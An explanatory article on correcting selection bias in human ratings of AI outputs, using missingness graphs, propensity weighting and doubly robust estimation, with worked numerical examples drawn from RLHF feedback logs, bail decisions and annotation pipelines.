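# Correcting selection bias in human feedback on AI outputs with missingness graphs

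## Human feedback on AI outputs and the outputs that go unrated

Companies that build AI systems ask people to rate the systems' outputs and use the ratings to train later versions, but people rate only some of the outputs. A user who reads a chatbot's answer may press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or may press nothing, and the rated answers may be better or worse than the unrated ones. If so, a figure calculated from the rated answers will be wrong for the full set of answers. Statisticians call this error selection bias.

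A missingness graph is a causal diagram with extra nodes that show whether each value was recorded. Researchers can use it to work out which quantities can still be determined from data with gaps of this kind. Little published work applies missingness graphs to feedback on AI outputs, although they suit the problem well.

### Ratings, comparisons and reward models

Feedback comes in two main forms. In a *rating*, a person judges one output, meaning one response of the system to one prompt, for example with a thumbs up or down or a score from 1 to 5. In a *comparison*, a person sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and often keep ratings as supplementary information. Developers can also turn ratings into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer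 to a prompt with a lower-rated one, and some training methods use single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings directly.

Both kinds of feedback are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Lambert credits with the success of ChatGPT's release. RLHF is now one stage in a longer training process, and AI models supply many of the judgments that people once gave, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. In the basic recipe, developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, a separate model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the reward. Third, they have the language model write many new answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become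 more likely.

In that last step, the reward model scores whatever the language model writes, including kinds of answers that no person judged. So it matters a good deal whether the judged answers were typical.

To get from people's choices to numerical rewards, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one, as *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, is a ranking model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two outputs. Then

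P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A and B even odds of being chosen. If A's reward is higher by 1, A is chosen 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, A is chosen 88% of the time. Training finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs.

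Only the difference between rewards enters the formula, so adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted choice the same. Comparisons therefore place outputs relative to one another but do not set a threshold above which an output counts as good. Lambert also observes that the chosen answer is often just the best of those shown, and all of them may be wrong. A developer who wants to know what share of outputs is good needs ratings. A reward model for good-or-bad ratings can apply the logistic function to each output's reward, r, so that σ(r) is the probability of a good rating and a reward of zero means even odds. Lambert describes similar training for models that predict whether an answer is correct.

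All of this assumes that, for a given prompt, one response has some fixed probability of beating another, and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) states this assumption and then questions it, and Lambert also observes that people's preferences can shift as they label successive examples. Selection bias would arise even if the assumption held exactly, and it is easier to see under that assumption.

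### The selective labels problem

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from research on bail. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or free, and the decision depends on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) point out in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that judges make millions of these decisions every year, which makes bail seem well suited to machine learning. Researchers could train a model on past cases to predict who will commit a crime, then compare its predictions with the judges' decisions.

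A defendant in jail has no chance to reoffend or miss a court date, so the outcome column is blank for everyone the judges detained. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation *selective labels*, meaning that human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. The cases with outcomes are not a random sample of the population, because the judges decided whom to release.

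The bias is worse if judges chose whom to release on grounds that the data omit. Suppose two defendants have the same age, charge and record on file, but one has an employer willing to vouch for them, which nobody records. The judge releases that one and detains the other. If the judge is good at reading such signs, the released defendants with this file will reoffend less often than the detained ones would have. An analyst who relies on the released defendants will then underestimate the reoffending rate for the whole group, even after matching on everything in the file.

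As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains, the analyst wants P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the recorded features. A model trained on the labelled cases instead estimates P(Y | X, selected), which also conditions on a human having chosen to let the outcome happen. The two probabilities can be very different, and nothing in the training procedure shows that the model has estimated the second instead of the first.

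Ordinary testing may also miss selection bias. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data record whether an out-of-home placement followed within two years only for the reports that workers screened in. The researchers trained a model on these reports, using a version of the data with partly artificial labels in which workers were right about the reports they confidently dismissed. The model's scores did not generalize to the dismissed reports. Testing on screened-in reports did not reveal this failure, but adding the confidently dismissed reports to the test set did. With the real labels, they found no difference in overall performance, probably because their model could predict few dismissals with high confidence. Selection does not always do visible damage, but a test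 set that went through the same selection is a poor way to detect such damage.

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, describe the same structure in lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and in hiring, where a firm never sees how a rejected candidate would have performed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls the problem "ubiquitous" and recalls meeting it as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When the algorithm rejected a loan that the loan officers had made, its decision was easy to check against the repayment record. But there was no such record when the algorithm approved a loan that the officers had refused. The officers had also relied on what D'Amour calls "intangibles",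 which were not in any database.

### Answers that nobody rates

These papers study courts, banks and hotlines, but they apply directly to AI feedback. An output corresponds to a defendant, and the decision to rate the output corresponds to the decision to release the defendant.

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers. Users rate 400 of them good and 100 bad, and leave 9,500 unrated. For every answer, the developer's log contains features X, such as the type of prompt, the length and the full text, and a rating indicator R, which is 1 if a user rated the answer and 0 if not. The recorded rating is good or bad when R is 1 and blank when R is 0.

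Y, as distinct from the recorded rating, is the rating a person would give an answer if they rated it, whether or not they do. All 10,000 answers have a Y, and the log contains 500 of them. Similarly, the outcome of interest in D'Amour's lending case is whether an applicant would default on a loan, which is defined even for an applicant who never got one. An answer's actual quality, Q, affects its rating, but nobody measures Q directly.

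The feedback case looks harder than bail in one respect. A judge has to guess what the defendant will do, and the guess may have little to do with what happens. A user who reads an answer has usually formed an opinion of it before deciding whether to rate it, so the opinion that would determine the rating can also affect whether the developer ever sees one.

The developer wants the distribution of Y over all the answers, rated or not. In the example, this is the share of the 10,000 answers that are good. For training, the developer wants more detail than a single number, namely the reward function that would have produced those ratings, so that a reward model gives sensible scores to every kind of answer. Both targets cover all outputs, but the developer has ratings only for the outputs people chose to rate.

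The obvious estimate is 400 out of 500, or 80%. This is correct if the rated answers are representative of all the answers. It is too low if annoyed users are more likely to rate answers than satisfied users, and too high if they are less likely to.

### Why more ratings of the same kind do not help

Collecting more ratings makes a doubtful estimate more precise but doesn't correct its selection bias. With 500 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval around 80% runs from about 76.5% to 83.5%. If the assistant gives a million answers and users rate 50,000 of them, with everyone behaving as before, the interval shrinks to between 79.6% and 80.4%. But it is still an interval for the share of good answers *among the kind of answers that users rate*. If that share differs from the share among all answers by thirty points, the extra ratings don't reduce the difference, and the narrow interval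 makes the wrong number look trustworthy.

Chen and colleagues state the general version for a classifier, a model that assigns each case to a category. As the sample grows, the classifier's error rate on the labelled cases converges to its true error rate among the kind of cases that get labelled, which generally differs from its error rate in the whole population.

A more basic difficulty is that some cases never have an observed outcome, however much data is collected. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. If no judge ever releases such defendants, court records will never contain an outcome for any of them, and any prediction about them must be extrapolated from other people. Similarly, an AI answer that goes straight into another program, with no human reader, has no chance of being rated.

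More data would help if the developer could choose which answers people rate, because that would change the selection itself. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes *offline* RLHF, where the developer has a fixed set of preferences collected beforehand, from *online* RLHF, where the developer can gather more during training. Only a developer in the online setting could make that choice.

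Statisticians distinguish two problems here. *Identification* is the problem of whether the distribution of the recorded data, together with stated assumptions, determines the quantity of interest. It assumes an unlimited sample, so chance plays no part. *Estimation* is the problem of calculating the quantity from a finite sample and working out the margin of error. Sampling noise is an estimation problem, and more data reduces it. Selection bias is primarily an identification problem. If two different answers to the developer's question would produce the same distribution of recorded data, no estimator can determine which is correct, however much data it uses.

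Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study how accurate and how fair an algorithm can be when outcomes are visible only for selected people. They trace this problem to econometric work by Heckman and Manski in the 1970s and 1980s. Without assuming anything about how people were selected, they can narrow the possibilities to a range for particular measures of accuracy and fairness. If they assume that selection carries no further information about the outcome once the recorded attributes are known, the data determine a single result, which they then estimate.

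The same data can also identify one quantity but not another. D'Amour explains one such result, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, about a randomised trial in which only some human decision-makers get advice from an AI system. The trial identifies the difference in performance between the two groups, even though many outcomes are missing, but it does not identify how well the AI system would do on its own. In the simplest case, with a single group of humans to compare against, the width of the range of possible values is proportional to the share of cases that the humans turned down and the AI system would have accepted. Enlarging the trial does not change that share.

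For the 10,000 answers the gap is easy to write down:

share of all answers that are good = 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × (share of *unrated* answers that are good).

The log doesn't show how many of the 9,500 unrated answers are good. If 7,600 are, then 8,000 of the 10,000 answers are good, or 80%, the same share as among the rated answers. If only 3,800 are, the total is 4,200, or 42%, and users rated about one in ten good answers but only one in 58 bad ones. The log would be the same in both cases, with 400 good ratings, 100 bad ratings and 9,500 blanks. To judge which total is closer to the truth, the developer has to know something about why users rated some answers and not others.

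## How a missingness graph represents unrated outputs

A developer can usually only guess why users rated some answers and not others. A missingness graph represents that guess precisely enough to use in calculations. Mohan, Pearl and Tian introduced these graphs in 2013, and *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2019) reviews the work that followed. The review's examples come from surveys and medicine, but the theory is general, and applying it to AI feedback mostly means relabelling the nodes.

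### Nodes and arrows

Mohan and Pearl begin with a school study of obesity in which records supply every pupil's age and gender, but some pupils do not reveal their weight. A missingness graph has up to five kinds of node, and AI feedback has examples of all of them.

| Kind of node | School study | Feedback on AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded in every case | age, gender | prompt and output text (X) |
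| Recorded in some cases | obesity | rating (Y) |
| Latent, meaning never recorded | any unmeasured cause | quality (Q), the rater's strictness and free time |
| Indicator | whether the pupil gave a weight | whether the user rated the answer (R) |
| Recorded value | obese, not obese or blank | good, bad or blank |

The recorded rating equals Y if R = 1 and is blank if R = 0, so its node has two incoming arrows, from Y and from R, and no outgoing ones. (Mohan and Pearl write 1 for a missing value and 0 for a recorded one, so their formulas look reversed.)

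An arrow from A to B means that A may affect B directly, though the effect may be tiny. Leaving the arrow out is a much stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct effect. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the variables are ordered so that causes come before effects, each variable is independent of the other earlier variables, given those with arrows into it. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables puts no restriction on the data, because all of the graph's assumptions come from missing arrows.

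By convention, the graph has no arrow from R to Y. Nabi and colleagues treat a variable such as Y as the value that would appear if someone intervened and set R to 1, so whether the person actually rates the answer does not change it. If a pop-up request irritates people into giving harsher ratings, a user has one rating with the pop-up and another without it, and the developer has to decide which one Y represents.

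Most of the feedback graph is uncontroversial. The prompt affects the output text, and both affect quality, since how good an answer is depends on the question. Quality affects the rating. The text also affects the rating directly, because a confident tone can lead people to rate a wrong answer highly. The rater affects it too, because some people are stricter than others.

The arrows into R are harder to settle. The prompt may affect R, for example if the rating buttons are more prominent in a code editor than in a chat window. The rater may affect it too, since some people have more time or like giving feedback. Quality and the rating the user has in mind may also affect it. Whether the developer can correct the selection bias depends largely on which of these arrows belong in the graph.

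### Reading the paths between Y and R

The developer needs to know whether Y and R are still associated among answers with the same recorded features. A rule called *d-separation* lets the developer determine this from the graph alone, by checking every path between the two nodes. A path is any route along the arrows, with or against their direction. Whether a path carries an association between its ends depends on how the arrows meet along it. *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the patterns that matter.

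In a *chain*, such as prompt → quality → rating, the first variable is associated with the last through the middle one. Hard prompts get worse answers, and worse answers get worse ratings. Conditioning on the middle variable, which means holding it fixed, blocks the path, so this chain no longer connects the prompt to the rating among answers of equal quality.

A *fork* has a common cause in the middle, as in quality ← prompt → R. Suppose the assistant is better at code than at chat, and users rate code more often. Then rated answers are better on average than unrated ones, even if no user considers quality when deciding whether to rate. Conditioning on the prompt blocks this path too.

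A *collider* is a middle variable with arrows pointing into it from both sides. It behaves the opposite way, blocking the path unless the developer conditions on it or on anything it affects. For example, users might send a follow-up message when an answer is poor, and also when they have time to chat, which gives the path quality → follow-up ← free time. If the developer ignores follow-ups, this path creates no association between quality and free time, and the two may be unrelated. But among only the answers that got a follow-up, they are associated, because if the user had no free time, the answer was probably poor.

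A set of variables *d-separates* Y and R if it blocks every path between them. Y and R are then independent given that set in every distribution that fits the graph.

### Missing completely at random, at random and not at random

Statisticians sort missing data into three classes, and Mohan and Pearl show how to read the class from the graph. Suppose a developer requests ratings for one in twenty answers, chosen at random, and every user asked responds. No variable has an arrow into R, so the only path between Y and R runs through the recorded rating, which is a collider. The ratings are therefore *missing completely at random* (MCAR). The rated answers are representative, so the raw share of good ones is correct apart from sampling noise.

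Now suppose that only the prompt affects R. Paths such as Y ← quality ← prompt → R connect the rating to the decision to rate, but they all run through the prompt, which is logged, so conditioning on the prompt blocks them. The ratings are then *missing at random* (MAR). Several authors have complained about this name because the rated answers are not a random sample of all answers, but only resemble one among answers with the same recorded features.

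Every other case is *missing not at random* (MNAR). Users may press the button because they are annoyed, which adds a direct arrow from Y to R that no recorded feature can block. Statisticians call this self-censoring, and the graph alone is then not enough to make the share of good answers recoverable. Quality may also affect R, which opens the path Y ← quality → R through an unmeasured variable. Or strict people may be more inclined to give feedback, which opens a path through the rater. If the log identifies users, the developer might be able to block that last path by adding the user to X.

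The three classes go back to a 1976 paper by Rubin. That paper did not contain the term MCAR, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, and its definition of MAR differs from the one in the graph. Rubin required that the particular pattern of blanks that occurred have the same probability, given the recorded values, whatever the missing values are. Seaman and colleagues call this "realised" MAR. Most later authors have required the same of every pattern and every dataset that might have occurred, or "everywhere" MAR, and several of them cited Rubin for it.

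The confusion led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to disagree in an exchange of letters about whether a dataset with no missing values was MAR. Each was right under his own definition of MAR. Heitjan said the data were MAR because there were no missing values that could violate the condition. Diggle said they were not, because in some other sample a value could have affected whether it was recorded.

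The graphical condition concerns variables rather than particular events. It requires R to be independent of Y given X, whatever values they take. With one rating per answer, this is equivalent to everywhere MAR. With several ratings, the two conditions can differ. Mathur and colleagues give the example of people who permanently drop out of a study. Similarly, a user might stop rating after an answer they disliked. The graph then has an arrow from a partly recorded rating to a later indicator, which violates the graphical condition. Everywhere MAR can still hold, because the earlier rating is recorded whenever the user still has to decide whether to rate.

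Before 1976, researchers commonly assumed that values went missing entirely by chance. Rubin then proved that they could ignore the process that caused the missing values under a weaker condition, missing at random (MAR), and methods and textbooks based on MAR followed. Mohan and Pearl complain that this led to a culture "with a tendency to blindly assume MAR", although Rubin's paper urged statisticians to model the process explicitly.

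### Recovering the share of good answers

Researchers who use missingness graphs often call an identified quantity *recoverable*. *Recoverability of Joint Distribution from Missing Data* (Tian, 2016) defines a quantity as recoverable if it has the same value in any two models that fit the graph and give the same distribution of recorded data, with every observed probability above zero. The totals of 80% and 42% good answers came from two models with identical logs, so the share of good answers is unrecoverable under a graph that permits both models. Recoverability depends on both the question and the graph, so nobody can establish it by inspecting the data alone.

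Under MAR the whole joint distribution of ratings and features is recoverable, and the proof takes two lines:

P(Y, X) = P(Y | X) P(X)

P(Y, X) = P(Y | X, R = 1) P(X).

The first line is the product rule and holds for any two variables. The second uses MAR. Since Y and R are independent given X, looking only at the rated answers among those with features X doesn't change the distribution of Y. For a rated answer, Y is the recorded rating, so the log contains everything on the right-hand side. The unrated answers still help determine P(X).

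Suppose that the developer's 10,000 answers consist of code and chat, and that the log breaks down as follows.

| | Answers | Rated | Rated good | Good among rated | Chance of a rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 2,000 | 400 | 340 | 85% | 20% |
| Chat | 8,000 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.25% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 5% |

Code makes up 80% of the rated answers but only 20% of all answers, and the assistant is better at code. If the type of prompt is the only thing that links the rating to the decision to rate, the corrected share is

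0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.17 + 0.48 = 65%.

The raw figure of 80% was fifteen points too high. The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends mostly on 100 chat ratings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 73%, roughly twice as wide as the interval around the raw figure, but it is an interval for the right quantity if the assumption holds.

The formula also needs *positivity*, meaning that every kind of answer has some chance of being rated, which is not true of answers that go straight into another program. Positivity is awkward to apply when X includes the full text, because almost every text is unique and has either one rating or none. The developer must then use a model that pools similar answers, and the result depends on which answers the model treats as similar.

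### Weighting by the chance of a rating

Many researchers make the same correction with *inverse-propensity weighting*, which weights each rated answer by one divided by its *propensity*, the probability of its being rated. Here a rated code answer stands for 5 code answers and a rated chat answer for 80 chat answers. The 340 good code ratings represent 1,700 good answers, and the 60 good chat ratings represent 4,800. The total is 6,500 out of 10,000, or 65% again.

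The agreement is no coincidence. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(Y, X) = P(Y, X, R = 1) / P(R = 1 | Y, X).

Under MAR, the denominator reduces to the propensity, P(R = 1 | X). The numerator is P(Y | X, R = 1) P(R = 1 | X) P(X), so the propensity cancels and leaves the earlier formula, P(Y | X, R = 1) P(X).

The identity holds for any graph, with or without MAR, as long as the propensity is never zero. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (Guo and Nabi, 2026) builds a general theory on it. When MAR fails, the denominator is the difficult part, because the propensity depends on Y as well as X, and Y is missing for every unrated answer. Nabi and colleagues show that the joint distribution is recoverable exactly when this propensity is positive and itself recoverable, so correcting for missing ratings requires working out what makes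 people rate.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two routes. The developer builds one model, m(X), that predicts the chance of a good rating, and another, π(X), that predicts the propensity. The estimate is the average over all answers of

m(X) + (R / π(X)) × (Y − m(X)),

with Y equal to 1 for good and 0 for bad. The second term is zero for unrated answers, and for rated ones it corrects the prediction by the weighted error. Suppose m(X) is wrong and predicts 80% for everything, while the propensities are right. Code then has 20 more good ratings than predicted and chat has 20 fewer. With weights of 5 and 80, these errors come to +100 and −1,600, which lowers the estimate by 1,500 answers in 10,000, from 80% to 65%. Suppose instead that π(X) is wrong, at 5% for everything, and m(X) is right. The errors within each type then add up to zero, so the wrong weights do no harm, and the estimate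 is again 65%. One correct model is enough. But both models use only X, so the method offers no protection if the rating itself affects whether people rate.

### When adjusting for a recorded feature makes the estimate worse

Putting everything in the log into X can introduce bias, because some of the logged variables may be colliders. In the follow-up message example, suppose there are 4,000 answers, with 1,000 for each combination of good or bad answer and busy or free user. Busy users rate 1% of answers and free users rate 10%, regardless of quality. Users send a follow-up unless they are busy and the answer was good.

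Users rate 110 good answers and 110 bad ones, so the raw share of good answers is 50%, which is correct. The developer then adjusts for whether an answer had a follow-up. Of the 3,000 answers with a follow-up, users rated 210, and 100 of those (47.6%) were good. Of the 1,000 without one, users rated 10, all good. The adjusted share is 0.75 × 0.476 + 0.25 × 1, or about 61%, so the adjustment introduced a selection bias that the raw share didn't have.

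Mathur and colleagues found what looks like the same effect in a Stockholm health survey. They examined whether people who first identified as non-heterosexual were more likely to report a different identity later. Many participants did not answer the later survey, so the researchers predicted the missing answers. Income plausibly shares unmeasured causes with both the later answer and the decision to respond, which would make it a collider. Including income in the prediction model consistently moved the estimated ratio towards no difference. The researchers expected a shift in this direction from their graph, but without the real answers they cannot tell which estimate was closer to the truth.

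They also prove a result about choosing X. If any set of features makes MAR hold, then, with some technical exceptions, so does the set of all fully recorded features that affect either the variables under study or whether those variables are recorded. For feedback, this means keeping features that influence the rating or the decision to rate and dropping those that are merely correlated with them. The developer needs only a rough idea of what causes what. But if no set of features achieves MAR, including features that affect only the decision to rate can amplify the bias, so Mathur and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis without those features.

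In the follow-up example, free time may instead play no role, and each extra message may simply give the user another chance to notice the rating button. If so, follow-ups affect R directly, conditioning on them blocks the path from quality to R, and the adjusted figure of 61% is correct. The log is the same under both explanations. Mohan and Pearl use a similar pair of graphs to prove that no procedure can give the right answer whenever one is obtainable unless it uses causal assumptions as well as the data.

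### Where the arrows come from

A missingness graph is built from judgments people can make, such as whether an annoyed user is more likely to press a rating button, or whether the button is easier to find in one product than another. The independences then follow by d-separation. A developer could instead assume outright that R is independent of Y given X, but few people can judge such a statement directly. Nabi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"*, add that some lists of independence assumptions make recovery possible on paper but correspond to no plausible process that could have produced the data. Having to draw the process exposes such lists.

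Each arrow in the graph is an assumption, and feedback data are little help in checking it. Mohan and Pearl show that MAR is testable only if at least two variables are partly recorded. With a single rating per answer, we can always fill in the missing ratings so that they satisfy MAR. For example, if 85% of rated code answers and 60% of rated chat answers are good, we can fill in the same percentages for the unrated ones. MAR is therefore consistent with any log. With more partly recorded variables, a test can sometimes refute MAR but can never confirm it.

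Nabi and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper in reply to other statisticians, some of whom doubted that applied researchers could specify the right graph. They concede that it is hard to establish that *any* model of missing data is plausible, with or without a graph, and that a realistic one would usually include unmeasured common causes that prevent recovery. They also ask whether researchers, themselves included, make some assumptions out of belief or "for identification's sake". They suggest running the analysis under many different models and seeing how much the answer changes.

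Once someone supplies a graph, much of the remaining work can be automated. Guo and Nabi's algorithm takes the indicators one at a time and tries to express each propensity in terms of recorded data. Sometimes this requires a hypothetical intervention that sets another indicator to 1, which can itself introduce selection bias. The algorithm keeps a tree of these steps, removes the harmful ones, and returns either a formula or the place where recovery fails. Guo and Nabi have released it as a software package, flexMissing. It is useful when several variables are partly recorded and each may affect whether the others are recorded. It is unnecessary for one rating per answer under MAR, since the propensity can be estimated directly from the log.

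*Missing data and cluster graphs* (Scott, Valdano and Assaad, 2026) covers the case where nobody can draw the full graph. It uses a coarser graph, in which a single node can represent a group of variables and an arrow between two groups means that at least one variable in the first affects at least one in the second. A quantity counts as recoverable only if it is recoverable in every detailed graph that fits the coarse one. In the paper's simulations, estimates based on the correct coarse graph approached the true distribution as the sample grew. Estimates that assumed MCAR or MAR stopped improving at a distance of roughly 0.05 to 0.45 from the true distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1.

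The coarse version is deliberately conservative, and Scott and colleagues note that it can classify quantities as unrecoverable when a finer graph would show they can be recovered. For example, a single node for "the user" would have arrows to both Y and R, which makes the ratings MNAR if nobody records anything about users. But a user's strictness may affect only the rating, and their free time only whether they rate. If the two traits are also unrelated, a graph with separate nodes for them has no path through the user from Y to R, and the correction for code and chat works as before.

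## Where outputs are selected, and what is known about who rates what

The graph for the 10,000 answers had a single node, R, for whether the log contains a rating. Several decisions lie behind that node. Software generates an answer and decides whether to show it, a user or a paid annotator decides whether to judge it, and the developer decides whether to keep the judgment. R is 1 only if the answer gets through every stage. For an answer that depends on its user for a rating,

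P(R = 1) = P(shown) × P(rated | shown) × P(kept | rated).

Each factor may also depend on the answer's features and on the rating it would get. Inverse-propensity weighting divides by the whole product, so one unknown factor makes the weight unknown. Splitting R up is still useful because the developer often knows some of the factors exactly. When software makes a decision, the developer can log everything the software used. If it used only logged scores, that step leaves the ratings missing at random. People's reasons for rating or not rating rarely appear in logs.

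| Decision | Who decides | What has an arrow into R | Does the developer know the propensity? | Does every output have a chance? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generating the output | Software | Prompt, model version | Yes, by calculation | No, if the model never writes such outputs |
| Showing it to the user | Software | Scores of the candidates | Yes, with logged scores | No, if only the top candidate appears |
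| Sending it to annotators | A rule or an employee | The rule's inputs, or the employee's opinion | Only for a logged rule | No, if the rule excludes some conversations |
| Pressing the rating button | User | Prompt, interface, the user's habits, possibly quality and the rating | No | No, if nobody reads the output or the reader does not know about the button |
| Skipping | Annotator | Difficulty, the annotator's expertise and time | No, but logged skips help to estimate it | Usually, with enough annotators |
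| Discarding the rating | Developer | The rating itself | Yes | No, for the discarded kind |

### Generating an output

Whether generation counts as selection depends on the developer's question. If the developer asks what share of last month's answers were good, the generated answers are the whole population. But a reward model also has to score answers from later language models, so for a reward model they are only part of the population.

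Here the developer can calculate the propensity. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model as a function that takes a string of words and returns a probability for each possible next word. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the chance that the model would write that exact answer. The developer can therefore calculate how much more likely a new model is to write the answer than the old one was, and weight the answer's rating accordingly. Weighting cannot correct for answers that the old model had practically no chance of writing.

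Users write the prompts, which introduces selection that the software does not control. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that users' unstated objectives affect both the prompts they write and the feedback they give. For example, users who ask for harsh criticism of an essay may rate it highly, but the log contains no ratings of it from users who would hate it, because they don't ask for it. The paper's gold standard is an experiment that randomly assigns prompts and responses across a representative group of people.

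### Showing one answer out of four

Suppose the assistant writes four candidate answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The scores have an arrow into R. They are also related to quality, so the shown answers are better on average than the hidden ones. This selection is still compatible with MAR because the scores are in the log.

Positivity fails because the candidates ranked second, third and fourth have no chance of being rated, and no weight can make up for this. The harm is greatest where the reward model is wrong. If it gives low scores to correct but blunt answers, users never see those answers, so their ratings cannot fix the error, however many are collected.

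The software can restore positivity by showing one of the four candidates at random for a randomly chosen 5% of prompts, and the top candidate for the rest. Each lower-ranked candidate then has a 0.05 / 4 = 1.25% chance of appearing and a weight of 1 / 0.0125 = 80. The top candidate has a 0.95 + 0.0125 = 96.25% chance and a weight of about 1.04.

Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, and assume for now that every user rates what they see. Suppose also that 80% of top-ranked candidates are good, but only 40% of the others are.

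| | Candidates | Shown | Good among shown | Weight | Estimated number good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-ranked | 10,000 | 9,625 | 7,700 | 1.04 | 8,000 |
| Others | 30,000 | 375 | 150 | 80 | 12,000 |
| All | 40,000 | 10,000 | 7,850 | | 20,000 |

Good answers make up 78.5% of the answers users saw (the raw share) and 50% of all the candidates (the weighted share). A reward model has to tell all the candidates apart. The developer needs to log only the rank of each shown answer and the probability that the software would have shown it.

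Showing 375 users a lower-ranked answer results in about 150 more bad answers than showing everyone the top-ranked one. The estimate also depends heavily on those 375 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 54%. If users rate only one in twenty of the answers shown, at random, about 19 ratings have to represent 30,000 candidates, and the interval widens to roughly 33% to 67%. If the users who rate are not a random selection, the display weights still correct exactly for which answers were shown, but the bias from users' choices about whether to rate remains.

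Users sometimes decide whether a second answer is generated for comparison. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes a ChatGPT feature from 2023 that let people request a second answer to the same prompt and mark it as better, worse or the same. People who liked the first answer presumably had little reason to request another, so these comparisons probably over-represent prompts whose first answer was poor. By May 2024 the interface could also present two answers and ask the user to choose between them. If software triggers this question using only logged information, the developer knows the probability that a user is asked, but not the probability that the user responds.

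### Sending outputs to annotators

A developer who samples conversations by a fixed rule knows the propensity at this step too. Chatterji and colleagues did something similar when they randomly sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations for a study that used automatic classifiers instead of human annotators. They drew the conversations from a table that was itself a sample, and they adjusted their weights because the table's sampling rate had changed over time.

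They also excluded people who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, gave their age as under 18, or were not logged in, as well as conversations that users had deleted. There were good reasons for these exclusions, but the excluded conversations had no chance of selection, so the weights make the sample representative only of the remaining conversations. Deletion may also depend on quality, if users are more likely to delete a useless conversation than a helpful one.

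How long a developer keeps its data also affects whether it can correct for selection. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, used conversations with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to look at trends over a year, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for less time. Once a developer deletes the ordinary conversations, it still has the ratings but not the features of the unrated answers, which the correction for code and chat needs. Keeping monthly counts by type would be enough for that particular correction.

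The propensity is much harder to know when employees pick outputs by hand. An engineer who forwards surprising failures to annotators is selecting on quality and probably doesn't record why.

Without detailed task-routing logs, outside researchers cannot tell whether a company sent outputs to annotators at random, because a classifier flagged them, or because somebody found them interesting. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that these logs are often missing from the preference datasets available for analysis. According to the paper, the datasets typically contain the prompts, the candidate responses and the raters' choices. Timestamps are often available too, and rater identities less reliably so. The paper doesn't give a count of datasets, and companies may hold logs that they don't release.

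Routing can also affect the ratings themselves. One hypothesis in the paper, not yet tested, is that workers may rotate between labelling harmful content and ranking ordinary answers, and that strain from the first task could carry over into the second. If so, routing affects both which outputs get a judgment (R) and how the annotator judges them (Y). This creates a fork between R and Y that nobody can block without the routing logs.

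### Rating, skipping and discarding

Most chatbot answers never reach an annotator, so only the user can rate them. The developer doesn't know the probability that a user will rate a given answer (the propensity), and has no rule that specifies it. Some users have no real chance of rating anything. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 78 respondents had not reported giving feedback through ChatGPT's interface, and the most common reason, given by 34.6% of them, was that they hadn't known about the option. Their missing ratings do little harm if these users ask the same questions and judge answers the same way as everyone else, but do more if they are newcomers who ask different questions.

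A developer learns more from an annotator's skip than from a user's silence, because the developer knows that the annotator received the output. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had annotators check whether revised answers had fixed a known error. The annotators marked 16 of 110 examples as outside their expertise, and the researchers excluded these when calculating agreement. Such skips probably fall on specialised questions, which may also be the ones AI systems answer worst. The developer can log the skip and send the output to someone else, and positivity holds as long as someone available is competent to judge the output.

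When a developer discards a rating because of its value, the graph has an arrow directly from Y to R, which is self-censoring. The developer knows the rule and can restore the discarded ratings from the original file, but someone who has only the filtered dataset can't, because the discarded kind of rating has a propensity of zero.

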